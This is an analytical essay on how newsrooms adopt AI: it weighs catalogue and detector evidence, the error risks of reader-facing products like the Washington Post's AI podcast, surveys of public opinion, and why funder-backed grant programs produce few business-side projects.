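J·Index and the Field Report both depend heavily on what newsrooms choose to make public, so their similar conclusions don't necessarily confirm each other, even though two people reached them separately. If Reach describes Mantis Scribe at a conference and a trade magazine reports it, the tool can end up in both databases. Subscription pricing software that a publisher never discusses publicly will probably be in neither.

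Suppose an industry has 1,000 AI tools, 600 for production and 400 for the business, and newsrooms announce 30% of the production tools and 10% of the business tools. Anyone who catalogues every announcement will find 180 production tools and 40 business tools, and conclude that 18% of the tools are for the business, when the real figure is 40%. Other researchers who read the same announcements will get the same result. A larger catalogue reduces errors due to chance, but not the error caused by newsrooms announcing one kind of tool more often than the other.

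Gorchinskaya's searches for missing countries and tools find cases that the English-language trade press would probably overlook, but they also make her totals a poor guide to growth. J·Index had 2,127 cases when it opened at the end of June and over 50% more by early September. Newsrooms can't have taken up AI that fast, so most of the increase must come from her finding cases that already existed. Some of the growth in Padejski's catalogue could also come from newsrooms becoming more willing to talk about AI, or trade magazines more willing to write about it.

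### AI use found in the articles themselves

Evidence that doesn't depend on announcements would provide better confirmation. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers put online between June 15 and September 15, 2025. They ran each article through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram labeled 5.2% of the articles as AI-generated and another 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing, or 9.1% in all.

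A detector that often mistook human writing for AI could produce such a figure by itself. To check for this, the researchers ran Pangram on 5,029 opinion articles that three national newspapers published before December 2022, when almost nobody could have used ChatGPT. It flagged five, an error rate of 0.1%. At that rate, about 190 of the 17,059 flagged articles in the main sample would be mistakes, too few to change the result much. But Pangram may do worse on formulaic writing, such as local weather reports, than on national opinion pieces.

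They also compared Pangram with another detector, GPTZero, on 1,000 articles. GPTZero agreed with 98.4% of Pangram's human labels but only 78.4% of its AI labels. If those articles are typical and GPTZero was right every time the two disagreed, the AI share would be about 8.6%, because some flagged articles would drop out and some unflagged ones would be added. The estimate of roughly 9% is therefore fairly solid, even though two of the paper's authors work for the company that makes Pangram.

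Newspapers disclosed very little of this use. The researchers checked 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven told readers about the AI. They could find no public AI policy for 186 of the newspapers. The 200 newspapers are nearly twice as many as the organizations in the Field Report, although some share an owner. A researcher relying on public statements would have missed most of the 200.

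Ansari, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Automation*, applied three detectors to more than 40,000 articles from major, local and college news outlets. They found that AI use had increased substantially in recent years, especially in local and college news, and that AI often wrote the introduction while a person wrote the ending. GPTZero was one of their detectors, so the two teams' methods overlap a little, but neither team relied on newsrooms' self-reports.

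### Small newspapers use more AI than the catalogue suggests

Large national outlets, well-funded digital organizations and some nonprofits have most of the projects in Padejski's catalogue. But Russell and colleagues found that Pangram flagged 9.3% of articles at newspapers with a circulation below 100,000 and only 1.7% at larger ones. The gap is smaller when each newspaper is weighted equally, at 8.5% against 5.0%, and the circulation figures are mostly from 2019 and cover only about half the articles. Even so, small papers clearly publish more AI-written text than the catalogue suggests.

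Differences between owners help explain this. Pangram flagged more than 15% of the articles at Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, but under 1% at Hearst, even though Hearst built Assembly, one of the most elaborate meeting monitors in the country. A detector finds no trace of AI in a story that a reporter found through Assembly but wrote unaided. Articles made by pasting a press release into ChatGPT are easier to detect, but an editor at a small paper who does this hasn't built anything that a catalogue would include.

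The 9.1% figure is not an estimate of how many newsrooms use AI. It leaves out transcription, research and probably much light editing, as well as newspapers without the automatic feeds that the researchers used to collect articles. Only 1,453 of the 34,608 writers in the sample, about 4%, had any flagged articles, so the figure also doesn't mean that the average reporter has AI write one story in eleven.

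Surveys can pick up some of the AI use that detectors miss. In Digiday's survey of 40 publishing professionals, 93% said their companies used AI, compared with 42% in 2022, and 50% said their companies used it only internally. Digiday recruited the respondents from its own audience, and people who follow a trade publication about digital media may well work at companies that are keener on AI than most. Even if the 40 had been a random sample, the true figures could be anywhere from about 80% to 97% for any AI use and from about 35% to 65% for internal use only. The survey is still good evidence that AI use has become normal at companies whose staff follow Digiday, but it can't establish precise percentages.

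Managers may not know everything their staff do with AI, so they could answer a survey honestly but incorrectly. Fiji Sun's *Pacific media needs stronger AI strategy, research finds* (2026) describes a Google-supported survey of 49 people at 42 newsrooms in 11 countries. Of these, 36 used AI through personal accounts or a mix of personal and work accounts, which leaves the newsroom no record to check.

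### Which findings hold up

The finding that newsrooms mainly use AI for efficiency holds up best. The uses missing from the catalogue are mostly routine rather than ambitious, and survey respondents describe the same pattern. All About Newspapers' *WAN-IFRA’s 6th AI report reveals publishers’ perspective on value equation* gives results from more than 100 media leaders in the second quarter of 2025, of whom 75% reported efficiency improvements and only 9% could identify direct revenue gains. The 9% is not a count of business projects, since a publisher could try to earn money from AI and fail, but the contrast is what one would expect if Padejski is right.

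The shortage of business projects is probably real, though its size is uncertain. The catalogue's 20% could be too high because of grants or too low because of secrecy, and J·Index's 10% has some of the same problems. Padejski's stronger claim, that newsrooms have built the least for the threat they fear most, also depends on the interviews and on how one sorts the projects. For example, an audience tool that brings readers back every day may do more for subscriptions than a tool labeled "revenue."

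Growth in AI use is also well supported by Digiday's respondents and Ansari and colleagues' detectors. But a list of launches can't show how quickly the number of working tools has grown.

Padejski's claim about where adoption is concentrated needs the most rewording. Large and well-funded organizations seem to have built most of the well-known AI tools, but they don't necessarily use AI the most. Smaller newspapers appear to publish more AI-generated text.

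The detection study also complicates the finding that in-house tools bring little public exposure. Russell and colleagues found at least one hallucinated claim, such as an invented quote or a wrong statistic, in 41 of 100 articles that Pangram labeled AI-generated, compared with five of 100 labeled human-written. Some of the 41 probably came from tools that only staff could see, where an editor could have caught the mistake before publication but didn't.

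The conclusion that AI has not transformed journalism was reasonable at the end of 2025 and still describes most newsrooms, though it is already out of date at Scripps and McClatchy. The American Press Institute's *4 ways news leaders can guide AI adoption* reports that more than 50 local news leaders left a 2026 retreat on AI thinking they were at the beginning of adopting it. These leaders had chosen to spend half a day on the subject, so newsrooms that did not attend are unlikely to be much further along.

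### How to settle the rest

The easiest improvement would be to ask the 101 organizations which of their 160 projects are still running, how many people use each one and roughly what it costs. The answers would help the report account for abandoned tools and differences in project size, and a few research assistants could collect them in a couple of months.

Learning how other newsrooms use AI requires a random sample. Researchers could start from a list of all the news organizations in a country, divide it by size and type, and draw 300 at random. They would ask managers and staff separately which AI tools they use, and check the answers against software bills and account records. For each tool, they would record its purpose, how many people use it, and whether the newsroom built or bought it. If 20% of the sampled newsrooms had a business project, the margin of error would be about 4.5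 percentage points.

Some newsrooms would refuse to take part, perhaps including those with the most to hide. But researchers can run a detector on published articles without permission, so they could at least check whether the newsrooms that refused publish more AI-written text than those that agreed.

Researchers should also search for any public mention of each tool they find. If newsrooms had announced 20% of their production tools but only 10% of their business tools, business projects would be half as likely to become public. The 20% share of business projects in Padejski's catalogue would then imply a true share of about a third. With a few such disclosure rates, researchers could correct the existing catalogues instead of starting again.

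## Whether AI products shown to readers carry too much risk

Padejski warns newsrooms about AI products that readers use directly, such as summaries and chatbots, because they have proved far more prone to damaging errors than staff-only tools. Some publishers agree. NPR, the American public radio network, lets its staff use AI to transcribe interviews and search long documents, but not to write or edit stories or generate voices. Its standards editor, Tony Cavin, said in NHPR's *'Machine Gods,' NPR's new podcast about AI, is a unique business deal* (2026) that NPR had no great desire to be first, "because we've seen the damage".

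Other publishers keep launching these products, partly because a podcast or chatbot might attract an audience and advertisers, which a transcription tool can't do directly.

### The same error rate in two tools

Suppose a newspaper has two AI tools, and each makes a serious mistake, such as an invented quote, in 4% of what it produces. Staff use one to draft 50 articles a day, and an editor who reads every draft catches three out of four mistakes. The other is a chatbot that answers 5,000 questions from readers a day. These numbers are hypothetical.

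| | Drafting tool | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts or answers per day | 50 | 5,000 |
| Serious mistakes | 2 | 200 |
| Mistakes an editor catches | 1.5 | 0 |
| Mistakes that reach readers | 0.5 | 200 |
| Readers who see each one | 1,000 | 1 |
| Readers misled per day | 500 | 200 |

The chatbot releases 400 times as many mistakes. Its lack of an editor accounts for only a factor of four, and the remaining factor of 100 comes from the number of answers it gives. The newspaper couldn't realistically hire people to check them all. At two minutes per answer, it would need about 21 people working eight-hour days, and readers would have to wait for their answers.

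The drafting tool misleads more people than the chatbot, because a thousand people read each article. But they all read the same article, so one complaint can get it corrected for everyone who comes later. The chatbot's 200 wrong answers are in 200 separate conversations, most of which nobody at the newspaper will see. If one misled reader in 50 notices the mistake and posts it online, the chatbot causes four different embarrassments a day, while the drafting tool causes one every two days, with about 20 people complaining about it. A newspaper's reputation probably suffers more from many different mistakes than from one that many people saw.

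### The Washington Post's podcast

The Washington Post announced "Your Personal Podcast" on December 10, 2025. Users of its app could choose topics, a length and AI hosts, and the software made an episode from the Post's articles. *Washington Post's AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* (Tani, 2025) reports that within 48 hours, staff had found mispronunciations, misattributed and invented quotes, and passages that presented a source's opinion as the Post's own position. The Post's head of standards, Karen Pensiero, called the errors "frustrating", and another editor wanted the Post to pull the tool immediately.

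The Post had known about the problem. Tani (2025) reported three days later, in *'Iterate through'*, that between 68% and 84% of the scripts had failed in three rounds of internal testing. The review concluded that further small changes to the instructions were unlikely to help much. The product team still recommended launching the podcast, with a label calling it a work in progress.

Those failure rates make the scripts sound worse than they are, because testers had to pass or fail a whole script and the Post told them to fail it if in doubt. As with Civic Sunlight's meeting summaries, small error rates add up. If each statement in a 20-statement script had a 7% chance of a problem, about three scripts in four would fail. Still, listeners hear whole episodes, so the rate for whole scripts matters most to them.

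Software that turns an article into a podcast works in several steps, and each can introduce its own mistakes. Parsa Hejabi, a computer science PhD student, explains in Straight Arrow's *When AI converts news to audio, tone and truth can shift* that the software typically extracts the main information, ranks it, writes a script and generates the voices. It may miss a fact when extracting information or emphasize the wrong one when ranking it. When it writes the script, it has to add transitions and explanations that were not in the article, which is a likely source of the commentary that Post staff complained about.

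The Post said that companies develop digital products this way, and that it had clearly labeled the podcast a beta, or test version. A note in the app told listeners to "verify information" against the source material, according to NPR's *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI* (2025). This asks a lot of people who chose a podcast to avoid reading the articles. Jonathan Soma, who teaches data journalism at Columbia, told TheWrap that being right nine times out of ten is fine in the technology world, but that journalism has only its integrity. He recommends strict evaluation before a launch. The Post did evaluate its podcast, but released it despite the results.

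The Post kept the product, which was still in its app in June 2026.

### Products an editor can check

Forbes launched Daily Brief, a five-minute AI-voiced podcast about the day's top three stories, on May 29, 2026. Unlike the Post's podcast, each episode is the same for everyone, so a person can check it before it goes out. Lauren Soni, who runs product and technology at Forbes, said in Digiday's *AI podcast experiments march on with Forbes’ new daily audio briefing* that her teams had learned from the Post's experience.

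An editor can't do this for a podcast that differs for every listener. Much of the risk in the Post's product therefore came from personalization, which may not be worth the risk. A product executive at a rival company told Tani that personalization is among the features users request most often. Craig Robertson of the Reuters Institute disagreed, because the institute's research keeps finding that people worry about missing important stories.

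Some products reduce the risk by giving the AI less to do. The New Yorker uses AI voices to read its articles aloud, and its editor, David Remnick, says readers have largely embraced them. Software that reads a finished article aloud can mispronounce a name, but it has much less opportunity to invent a quote because it doesn't write the script.

In December 2025, Business Insider began a month-long pilot of stories bylined "Business Insider AI News Desk." Human editors oversaw the stories, which covered subjects such as executives' obituaries and the Powerball jackpot. Tani reported that by December 11 the site had published fewer than a dozen, and one had needed a minor correction. If there were 11 stories, one correction is compatible with a true correction rate from under 1% to about 40%, so the pilot had not yet shown much about accuracy. It did not cause an uproar like the Post's.

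Editors can miss errors in AI-generated text. In late 2022 and early 2023, the technology site CNET used its own AI tool to help produce 77 short explainers about personal finance. Editors wrote the outlines and edited the drafts. After an error visible to readers led to a full audit, CNET corrected 41 of the 77 explainers and paused the tool. Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, notes that CNET's editor said only a small number needed substantial correction. The models are far better now, but that may make the remaining mistakes harder to notice. Arana (2026), in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts*, reports that when The Daily Beast recently tried AI for 150-word summaries of news stories, an error got through despite safeguards.

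A publisher can also promise human review without providing much of it. One website for north London ran a story about a school in Enfield, Connecticut, that was to become apartments for seniors, confusing the town with Enfield in London. Press Gazette's *Robot local news reporter confuses Enfield, Connecticut, with North London* found six such mix-ups across the owner's 15 British sites, whose terms say that professional editors or journalists approve everything.

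### Errors that came from outside, and errors behind the scenes

Many of the best-known AI scandals did not involve a publisher's own AI product. In May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer printed a summer reading list that included books that don't exist. A freelancer had used AI to make the list for King Features, a syndication company. Sun-Times editors had not reviewed the section that contained it. The newspaper removed the section from its digital edition and began requiring material it buys to meet its editorial standards.

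In August and September 2025, a few months before its AI pilot, Business Insider removed 38 first-person essays over doubts about who had written them. The first two were by "Margaux Blanchard", a freelancer who had misrepresented their identity. The problem there was with vetting contributors, not with the AI pilot. Science magazine's news section made a similar mistake in 2026, when it published an article by someone impersonating a real British journalist, Caroline Williams. According to Tobitt, the magazine had dealt with the impostor only by email, and it removed the article three months later.

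Publishers are poorly equipped to stop unauthorized AI use. In a Press Gazette survey of more than 200 publishers, editors and journalists, 64% said their publication had no reliable way to check for it. Press Gazette was promoting its own detection tool at the time, but the figure is plausible given how many editors were fooled by AI-written copy.

AI tools that staff use internally have also caused public embarrassment. In May 2026, the Danish newspaper Berlingske suspended a journalist over an article with fabricated quotes and experts. An AI tool was supposed to summarize expert quotes from an earlier article, but nobody had given it that article, so it made up the results. Berlingske deleted seven paragraphs and corrected two other quotes. The New York Times published an AI summary of the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre's views as a quotation from him. CJR's *Did I Really Say That?*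 (2026) was written by one of the people to whom another European journalist attributed AI-fabricated quotes. That journalist apologized in March 2026.

These cases complicate Padejski's comparison but don't refute it. Journalists use AI behind the scenes constantly, while reader-facing products are fairly rare. If a country had 20 such products and two caused a scandal each, while 10,000 journalists used AI behind the scenes and 20 caused a scandal each, the journalists would cause ten times as many scandals, but each product would be 50 times as risky as each journalist. (These numbers are also invented.) Padejski is probably right about the risk per product, but a newsroom that avoids reader-facing AI is still exposed to most of the ways AI can embarrass it.

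### How often AI gets the news wrong

The largest test of AI answers about news came from the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC in October 2025. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters judged about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and major accuracy problems in 20%.

The test covered general chatbots, so neither figure is an error rate for publishers' own tools. Many of the problems were with sources, such as missing or misleading attribution. A chatbot that answers only from a publisher's archive should have fewer of these problems, though it can still misread an article or rely on an outdated one. The 20% figure is therefore more relevant to publishers' tools. The chatbots tested have also changed a great deal since the broadcasters collected their answers in mid-2025.

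A newer study, from Georgetown University and the University of Washington, tested summaries instead of answers. The summaries, written by ChatGPT and Gemini, left out an average of 51.6% of the central details, according to The National's *AI-generated summaries can manipulate memories, study says* (2026). The models did especially badly at describing an animated video of a car hitting a pedestrian. That is much harder than shortening a written article, so the figure probably overstates what a service like The Independent's Bulletin would omit.

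The study's other result is more worrying for publishers. Of the participants who read an accurate summary of the video, 83.6% answered a question about it correctly, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one. The mistake changed what people remembered, so if a news site corrects a summary an hour later, people who have already read it may still remember the mistake.

Publishers could easily measure their own tools' error rates. An editor could check 400 randomly chosen chatbot answers against the articles they drew on, and if 4% were wrong, the margin of error would be about two percentage points. The nearest public equivalent is the Post's internal tests, which were leaked.

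### What the public says about AI in news

In 2025, 56% of Americans said AI use would make them less confident in a news article and only 7% said it would make them more confident, according to Pew Research Center's *The Briefing*. The other 37% presumably thought it would make no difference or weren't sure.

The Minnesota Journalism Center and Poynter surveyed 1,128 American adults from March 6 to 10, 2025, using a panel that recruits households at random. *As newsrooms look to innovate with AI, Americans remain skeptical and distrusting* (Toff, 2025) reports that nearly half had no interest in getting news from a chatbot, and another 40% might use one if editors verified its answers. That condition is almost impossible to meet, as the example with 21 checkers suggests. Only 2% of respondents wanted newsrooms to put experimentation first even if it meant some mistakes, and the Post took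 roughly that approach nine months later. But only a fifth thought newsrooms should never use AI, while 58% would accept it if newsrooms set clear ethical guidelines first.

The Local Media Association, an American trade group, collected 1,417 responses between August 3 and 16, 2025. Of the respondents, 98.8% said it was important that a human be involved and review the content before publication. But many were uncomfortable with AI even when a newsroom had guided and verified it before publication, with 47.6% uncomfortable and 37.1% comfortable.

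Local Media Association's *How should newsrooms use AI?* (2025) also asked about 18 specific uses. Eight of them show the range:

| Use of AI | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Translating into other languages | 53.6% | 24.3% |
| Converting text to audio | 53.4% | 25.8% |
| Transcribing interviews | 49.0% | 31.3% |
| Summarizing stories into briefs | 39.1% | 37.9% |
| Writing first drafts | 31.7% | 46.1% |
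| Chatbots that answer readers' questions | 27.3% | 46.1% |
| Creating audio or podcasts | 14.3% | 63.7% |
| Writing stories without human review | 6.1% | 85.0% |

These readers seem to object most when AI decides what to say, and much less when it only changes the form of something a journalist wrote. Translation and text-to-audio are the two most acceptable items on the list, even though the public uses the results directly, while creating a podcast is among the least acceptable. This pattern fits the different receptions of The New Yorker's AI voices and the Post's AI hosts.

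The three surveys got different results partly because they asked different questions. Pew mentioned no safeguard in its question, so respondents could imagine anything from a spelling check to a fully automated article. Respondents to the Minnesota survey chose among a chatbot that sometimes makes mistakes, one with editors checking it, and no chatbot. The Local Media Association included a reassurance in its question about comfort.

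The surveys also reached different people. Newsrooms invited their own audiences to take the Local Media Association's survey, and nearly half of the respondents were 65 or older. These respondents are probably more loyal to local news than the average American, and perhaps more protective of it. The results describe existing readers fairly well, but not the younger people many AI products are meant to attract.

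Opposition may also have fallen since the Minnesota survey in March 2025. At that time, 40% of respondents had never used generative AI, and regular users were more confident in newsrooms that used it. Far more people use it now. People also don't always act as their survey answers suggest. Only 39.1% of the Local Media Association's respondents found AI summaries of stories acceptable, yet The Independent says that Bulletin, which consists of such summaries, plays a major part in its AI revenue.

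### Whether a news site needs a chatbot

Publishers who build chatbots hope readers will ask questions on their sites instead of going to ChatGPT. A reader who stays sees advertisements and may subscribe, and the publisher learns what people want to know. A publisher can also restrict its chatbot to its own reporting, which a general chatbot would mix with other material from the internet.

Werdmuller thinks people will keep asking the chatbot they already have, and that building another lets a newsroom claim to be experimenting without meeting a real need. Early experience seems to support this view. Digiday reported in June 2026 that publishers had raced to add chatbots but found it hard to get people to use them when ChatGPT and Gemini gave similar answers.

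The Minnesota survey supports the same conclusion. Among people who used AI at least weekly, 23% said they might get news from a chatbot that sometimes made mistakes, more than twice the share among the general public. Of those who had never used AI, 65% had no interest in a news chatbot. So most of the people who are most willing to try a publisher's chatbot already have a chatbot.

Yet the argument depends on the two chatbots giving similar answers. It is weaker for a specialist publisher whose archive is behind a paywall, or for civic tools that use records nobody else has collected. A lawyer who pays for a legal news service may well prefer answers that come only from that service.

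In May 2026 Forbes relaunched its list of the world's billionaires as an interactive database that staff had built with AI coding tools. The share of visitors who clicked through rose from about 1% to 24%, Soni said, though the old version was a static list, so almost any interactive replacement might have done better. Readers get filters and biographies rather than answers a chatbot generates on the spot, so the newsroom can check the content in advance.

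Publishers don't seem to have released the data that would settle the dispute. A publisher would need to report what share of visitors use its chatbot again a month later, and how many of their questions a general chatbot could have answered equally well. The total number of questions answered is not enough, because many people will try a new button once. The publisher should also count subscribers separately, because Werdmuller accepts that they may want a chatbot to search the archive.

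The publisher would also need to know whether the chatbot keeps people on the site or is used by people who would have stayed anyway. It could find out by showing the chatbot to a random half of its visitors. Suppose a site has a million new visitors a month, and 2,500 people subscribe from the half without the chatbot and 2,600 from the half with it. A gap of 100 after one month could easily be chance, but a gap of 400 after four months would be fairly convincing. The publisher could then compare the value of 100 extra subscribers a month with the cost of running the chatbot and correcting its mistakes.

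## Why newsrooms build so little for their own business

Padejski found relatively few projects aimed at revenue, subscriptions, membership, advertising or fundraising, such as a chatbot that would bring in 100 extra subscribers a month. Werdmuller's explanation for the shortage of these business projects is that newsrooms stick to the editorial work they are comfortable with unless someone from outside helps.

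Werdmuller is less certain in the commentary than its headline suggests, and asks whether such work requires outside help. Werdmuller has seen such help firsthand as senior director of technology at ProPublica, an investigative nonprofit that has two AI engineering fellows through a program run by the Lenfest Institute, which supports local journalism.

### The count without the grantees

Werdmuller counted 32 business-related projects, about 20% of the total. At most 15 came from newsrooms outside the American Journalism Project's AI programs, and none of those concerned fundraising.

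The business share at these other newsrooms should be a share of all the projects they built, so the grantees' editorial projects must also be subtracted from the 160. Werdmuller doesn't say how many editorial projects the grantees built. The table shows how much that number affects the share, assuming the grantees had exactly 17 business projects.

| Grantees' other projects | Business share at grantees | Business share elsewhere |
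|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% |
| 20 | 46% | 12% |
| 40 | 30% | 15% |
| 68 | 20% | 20% |

The difference would disappear only if the grantees had 68 other projects. About 30 newsrooms have received these grants, so they would need nearly three projects each, but the catalogue averages 1.6 per newsroom. Werdmuller is almost certainly right that the business share falls without the grantees. Anyone could replace the assumed numbers with real ones by comparing the list of grantees with the 160 profiles in the Knight Center's public database.

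Werdmuller's larger claim is about how newsrooms behave, so it makes more sense to count newsrooms than projects. Suppose 30 of the 101 organizations were grantees. If the other 15 business projects came from 15 different newsrooms, then 21% of the remaining 71 built something for their business without this funder's help. If five newsrooms built three each, only 7% did. Some of these newsrooms may have had money from another funder.

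The classification could also be misleading. A translation tool would normally count as routine production, but the American Journalism Project put translation in the revenue half of the program in its December 2024 round of grants, reasoning that new readers might become members. If Padejski or Werdmuller sorted such projects by the purpose of the grant, the grantees would look more business-minded than other newsrooms that built the same thing.

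### What another database contains

AI For Newsroom, a database run by the media consultant Sergei Yakupov, has an even smaller share of business projects. It lists 1,047 newsroom AI initiatives from roughly the past decade, and Langer found that only 77, or about 7%, are meant to make money. Roughly 30 of the 77 are licensing and platform deals, in which an AI company pays a publisher and the publisher may not have to build anything. The other 47 or so make up less than 5% of the database.

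The 7% isn't directly comparable with Werdmuller's 20%. Yakupov's database leaves out one-off experiments, such as a fundraiser asking ChatGPT to improve a donation email, and it covers many years before ChatGPT. Of its 77 initiatives, 66 are in Europe and North America, which may partly reflect where Yakupov has the most contacts.

Langer also found that 70% of the 77 initiatives list no major generative AI system, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. In those 54 entries, the database field for the system used is either blank or marked "Custom". A blank is weak evidence that an initiative uses no such system, and a custom system may include a generative model. The 70% also includes the licensing deals. Even if all 23 entries that list a model were among the 47 initiatives that aren't licensing deals, about half of those 47 would list none.

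The individual examples support Langer's conclusion. Most of the 47 initiatives predict what readers will do. The Scandinavian publisher Schibsted built a system in 2018 to predict who would buy a subscription, and the Swedish newspaper Dagens Nyheter built one in 2019 to predict who would cancel. The Swiss newspaper Neue Zürcher Zeitung has used machine learning to run its paywall since 2018.

All three are older than ChatGPT, and the Field Report counts only projects launched from late 2022 onward. A publisher that built a good paywall in 2018 and has improved it ever since could appear to have done nothing for its business. This probably explains part of the gap at large publishers, though not at small newsrooms that never had such a system.

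### How an adaptive paywall decides

A traditional metered paywall gives every reader the same number of free articles. An adaptive one estimates how likely each reader is to subscribe and decides whether to ask for payment. Real systems differ in detail, but a sensible rule is to show the paywall when

extra chance of subscribing × value of a subscription > chance of leaving × advertising lost

The "extra" matters because some readers would have subscribed anyway. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, a subscription is worth $120 and each page view earns two cents from advertising. A first-time visitor from a search engine would view three pages if nothing blocked them, and a regular reader would view 20.

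| | First-time visitor | Regular reader |
|---|---|---|
| Extra chance of subscribing | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| Expected subscription value | 1.2 cents | 60 cents |
| Advertising if the reader stays | 6 cents | 40 cents |
| Chance of leaving at the paywall | 95% | 60% |
| Expected advertising loss | 5.7 cents | 24 cents |
| Decision | Let the reader in | Show the paywall |

If the site has a million first-time visitors and 20,000 regular readers in a month, showing everyone the paywall brings in $24,000 in expected subscription revenue and loses $61,800 in advertising. Showing it only to the regular readers brings in $12,000 and loses $4,800, a gain of $7,200.

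A meter that stopped people after ten articles would treat these two readers in much the same way. The prediction helps with people whom an article count misjudges, such as someone who reads 30 recipes a month but would never pay for one, or an accountant who visits for the first time to read about a new tax rule and might subscribe immediately.

To identify these people, the system needs records of past visits and subscriptions, and preferably an experiment that shows the paywall to some readers at random. Without the experiment, it can confuse readers the paywall persuaded with those who would have subscribed anyway. It also needs enough subscriptions to learn from. If the paywall raised each regular reader's chance of subscribing by 0.5 percentage points, the site above would gain about 100 subscriptions a month, but a site with 1,000 regulars would gain five. A small newsroom could easily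 write the software today and still have too little data to run it well.

According to Langer, the Financial Times and Forbes also use AI to steer their paywalls, and Italy's Corriere della Sera uses Google's Gemini to vary subscription prices. Many nonprofit newsrooms have no paywall because they want everyone to read their work. They depend on donors and sponsors, so they have more use for software that helps with letters, pitches and research.

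### The American Journalism Project's grants

The American Journalism Project has raised more than $243 million since 2019 and helps 54 nonprofit local newsrooms build up their business operations, according to OpenAI's profile of the project's chief executive.

The American Journalism Project's AI program, the Product & AI Studio, began in 2023 with $5 million from OpenAI and up to $5 million in credits for using OpenAI's models. The original plan was to make about ten pilot grants, according to OpenAI's *Partnership with American Journalism Project to support local news*. The 13 newsrooms in the first group received between $25,000 and $200,000 each, according to the American Journalism Project's *Exploring emerging technologies*. The December 2024 round added $1.4 million for 28 newsrooms, or $50,000 each on average. Some newsrooms were in both groups, and Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet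 on local news* (2026) reports that 31 newsrooms received direct grants.

The 2024 round matters most for Werdmuller's argument because the funder chose the subject. The funder divided the newsrooms into small groups and assigned each group either revenue or civic information. The revenue groups were for people in revenue, business and product jobs. They worked on fundraising assistants, membership campaigns, audience growth and new products to sell, with help from project managers and outside specialists.

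Several of the resulting tools are modest and practical. The American Journalism Project's *Product & AI Studio* describes an analysis of more than 6,000 donor records for Centro de Periodismo Investigativo, an investigative newsroom in Puerto Rico. Sahan Journal, which covers immigrants and communities of color in Minnesota, got two custom GPTs, one about its audiences and one about its articles, that together produce material for pitches to advertisers and sponsors.

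The most impressive result came from four newsrooms that used AI to improve their giving campaigns, with help from a company called BlueLena. Their end-of-year donations rose by 30%, according to the American Journalism Project's *The Product & AI Studio expands with renewed OpenAI support* (2026). With the same increase, a newsroom that normally raised $200,000 at the end of the year would gain $60,000, more than the average grant.

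However, the American Journalism Project gives no figure for similar newsrooms that didn't take part. If donations to those newsrooms rose by 20%, perhaps because of the news that year, the program would account for only about a third of the participants' increase. BlueLena's staff may also have helped as much as the AI did. The Studio could separate the effects of the staff and the AI by giving some newsrooms BlueLena's ordinary help and others the same help with AI.

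OpenAI renewed its support in July 2026 with another $5 million and $3 million in credits over two years. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation has contributed $1.6 million in all. The Studio now plans to build tools that many newsrooms can share, starting with one for writing to donors.

### Lenfest's fellows and JournalismAI's challenge

The Lenfest Institute's program pays for people as well as software. It started in October 2024 with $10 million from OpenAI and Microsoft. Each company gave $2.5 million in cash and $2.5 million in credits, according to Nieman Lab's *The Lenfest Institute launches $10 million AI news program for big-city dailies* (2024). The program has put full-time AI engineers into 11 news organizations for two years. Lenfest's chief executive, Jim Friedlich, told Nieman Lab that each engineer was the newsroom's first full-time AI employee, according to Abu-Fadel's *OpenAI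 adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (2026).

When the program began, Friedlich said it would help newsrooms explore "AI business solutions". *What works best for AI experimentation in newsrooms* (Glaser, 2026) also lists revenue and audience growth among its subjects. Yet one of its best examples of a shared tool is mainly editorial. Dewey is a chatbot that searches The Philadelphia Inquirer's archive, and fellows at The Baltimore Banner and Chicago Public Media adapted it for their own newsrooms. Outside money evidently doesn't lead to business projects by itself. The American Journalism Project may have got more of them because it told some grantees to work on revenue.

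In September 2026, OpenAI added another $10 million, again half in cash and half in credits. Microsoft has not decided whether to continue after its current funding ends in 2027.

The JournalismAI Innovation Challenge is the most international of the three programs. It began in 2024 with support from the Google News Initiative, Google's program for news organizations, and its first round included 35 small newsrooms in 22 countries. In JournalismAI's *AI and the Newsroom next door*, the organizers credit AI with cutting costs and creating new revenue streams, among other benefits. But a new revenue stream could be worth anywhere from $500 to $500,000 a year, and the organizers have a stake in the program's success.

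### What the funders want

Tom Rubin, OpenAI's chief of intellectual property and content, told Axios that the partnerships fit the company's mission and show that its technology can benefit society. Axios has a similar arrangement, in which OpenAI helps pay for its expansion into new cities.

The public-spirited explanation may well be sincere, but OpenAI has other reasons to want good relations with newsrooms. The New York Times and eight newspapers owned by Alden Global Capital are suing it for copyright infringement. So are 60 other publishers that together control more than 500 outlets, according to Truthout's *The Entire Journalism Industry Is on a Collision Course With AI*, written by the head of one of those publishers. Credits also encourage newsrooms to use OpenAI's models, and they presumably cost the company less than their face value.

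The funders' products probably influence which projects get built. Companies that sell language models naturally support work that uses them, while a paywall like NZZ's needs a different kind of AI. Yakupov told Langer that the industry is "trapped" in thinking of AI as a way to create text and images, and that its most underrated use is making sense of messy data. The American Journalism Project's fundraising tools show that language models can also help a business, particularly one that depends on donations and has to write many letters.

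Intermediaries such as Lenfest have aims of their own. Lenfest won't fund newsrooms that plan to use AI mainly to replace human reporting and writing. That rule steers newsrooms away from some efficiency-first projects before they apply. Lenfest also owns the Inquirer, one of the 11 newsrooms in its program.

Grant applications can also make projects sound more ambitious than they turn out to be. A study of the Associated Press's AI program for small newsrooms found that promising dramatic change was critical to winning the grant, according to The Journalist's Resource. The program's managers lowered expectations once the work began. A newsroom that applies for a grant to reinvent its business may likewise end up with a more modest tool, such as one that drafts its newsletters.

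### The cost of building

Padejski found in the Cronkite School summary that AI prototypes are now cheap to build. That considerably weakens what used to be the obvious explanation for the shortage of business projects, the high cost of building AI. Nicolás Baintrub, a newsletter editor at Enlace Latino NC in North Carolina, isn't a programmer, but he built a translation process by describing what he wanted to ChatGPT. The newsletter it produced beat its subscription goals and attracted interest from sponsors.

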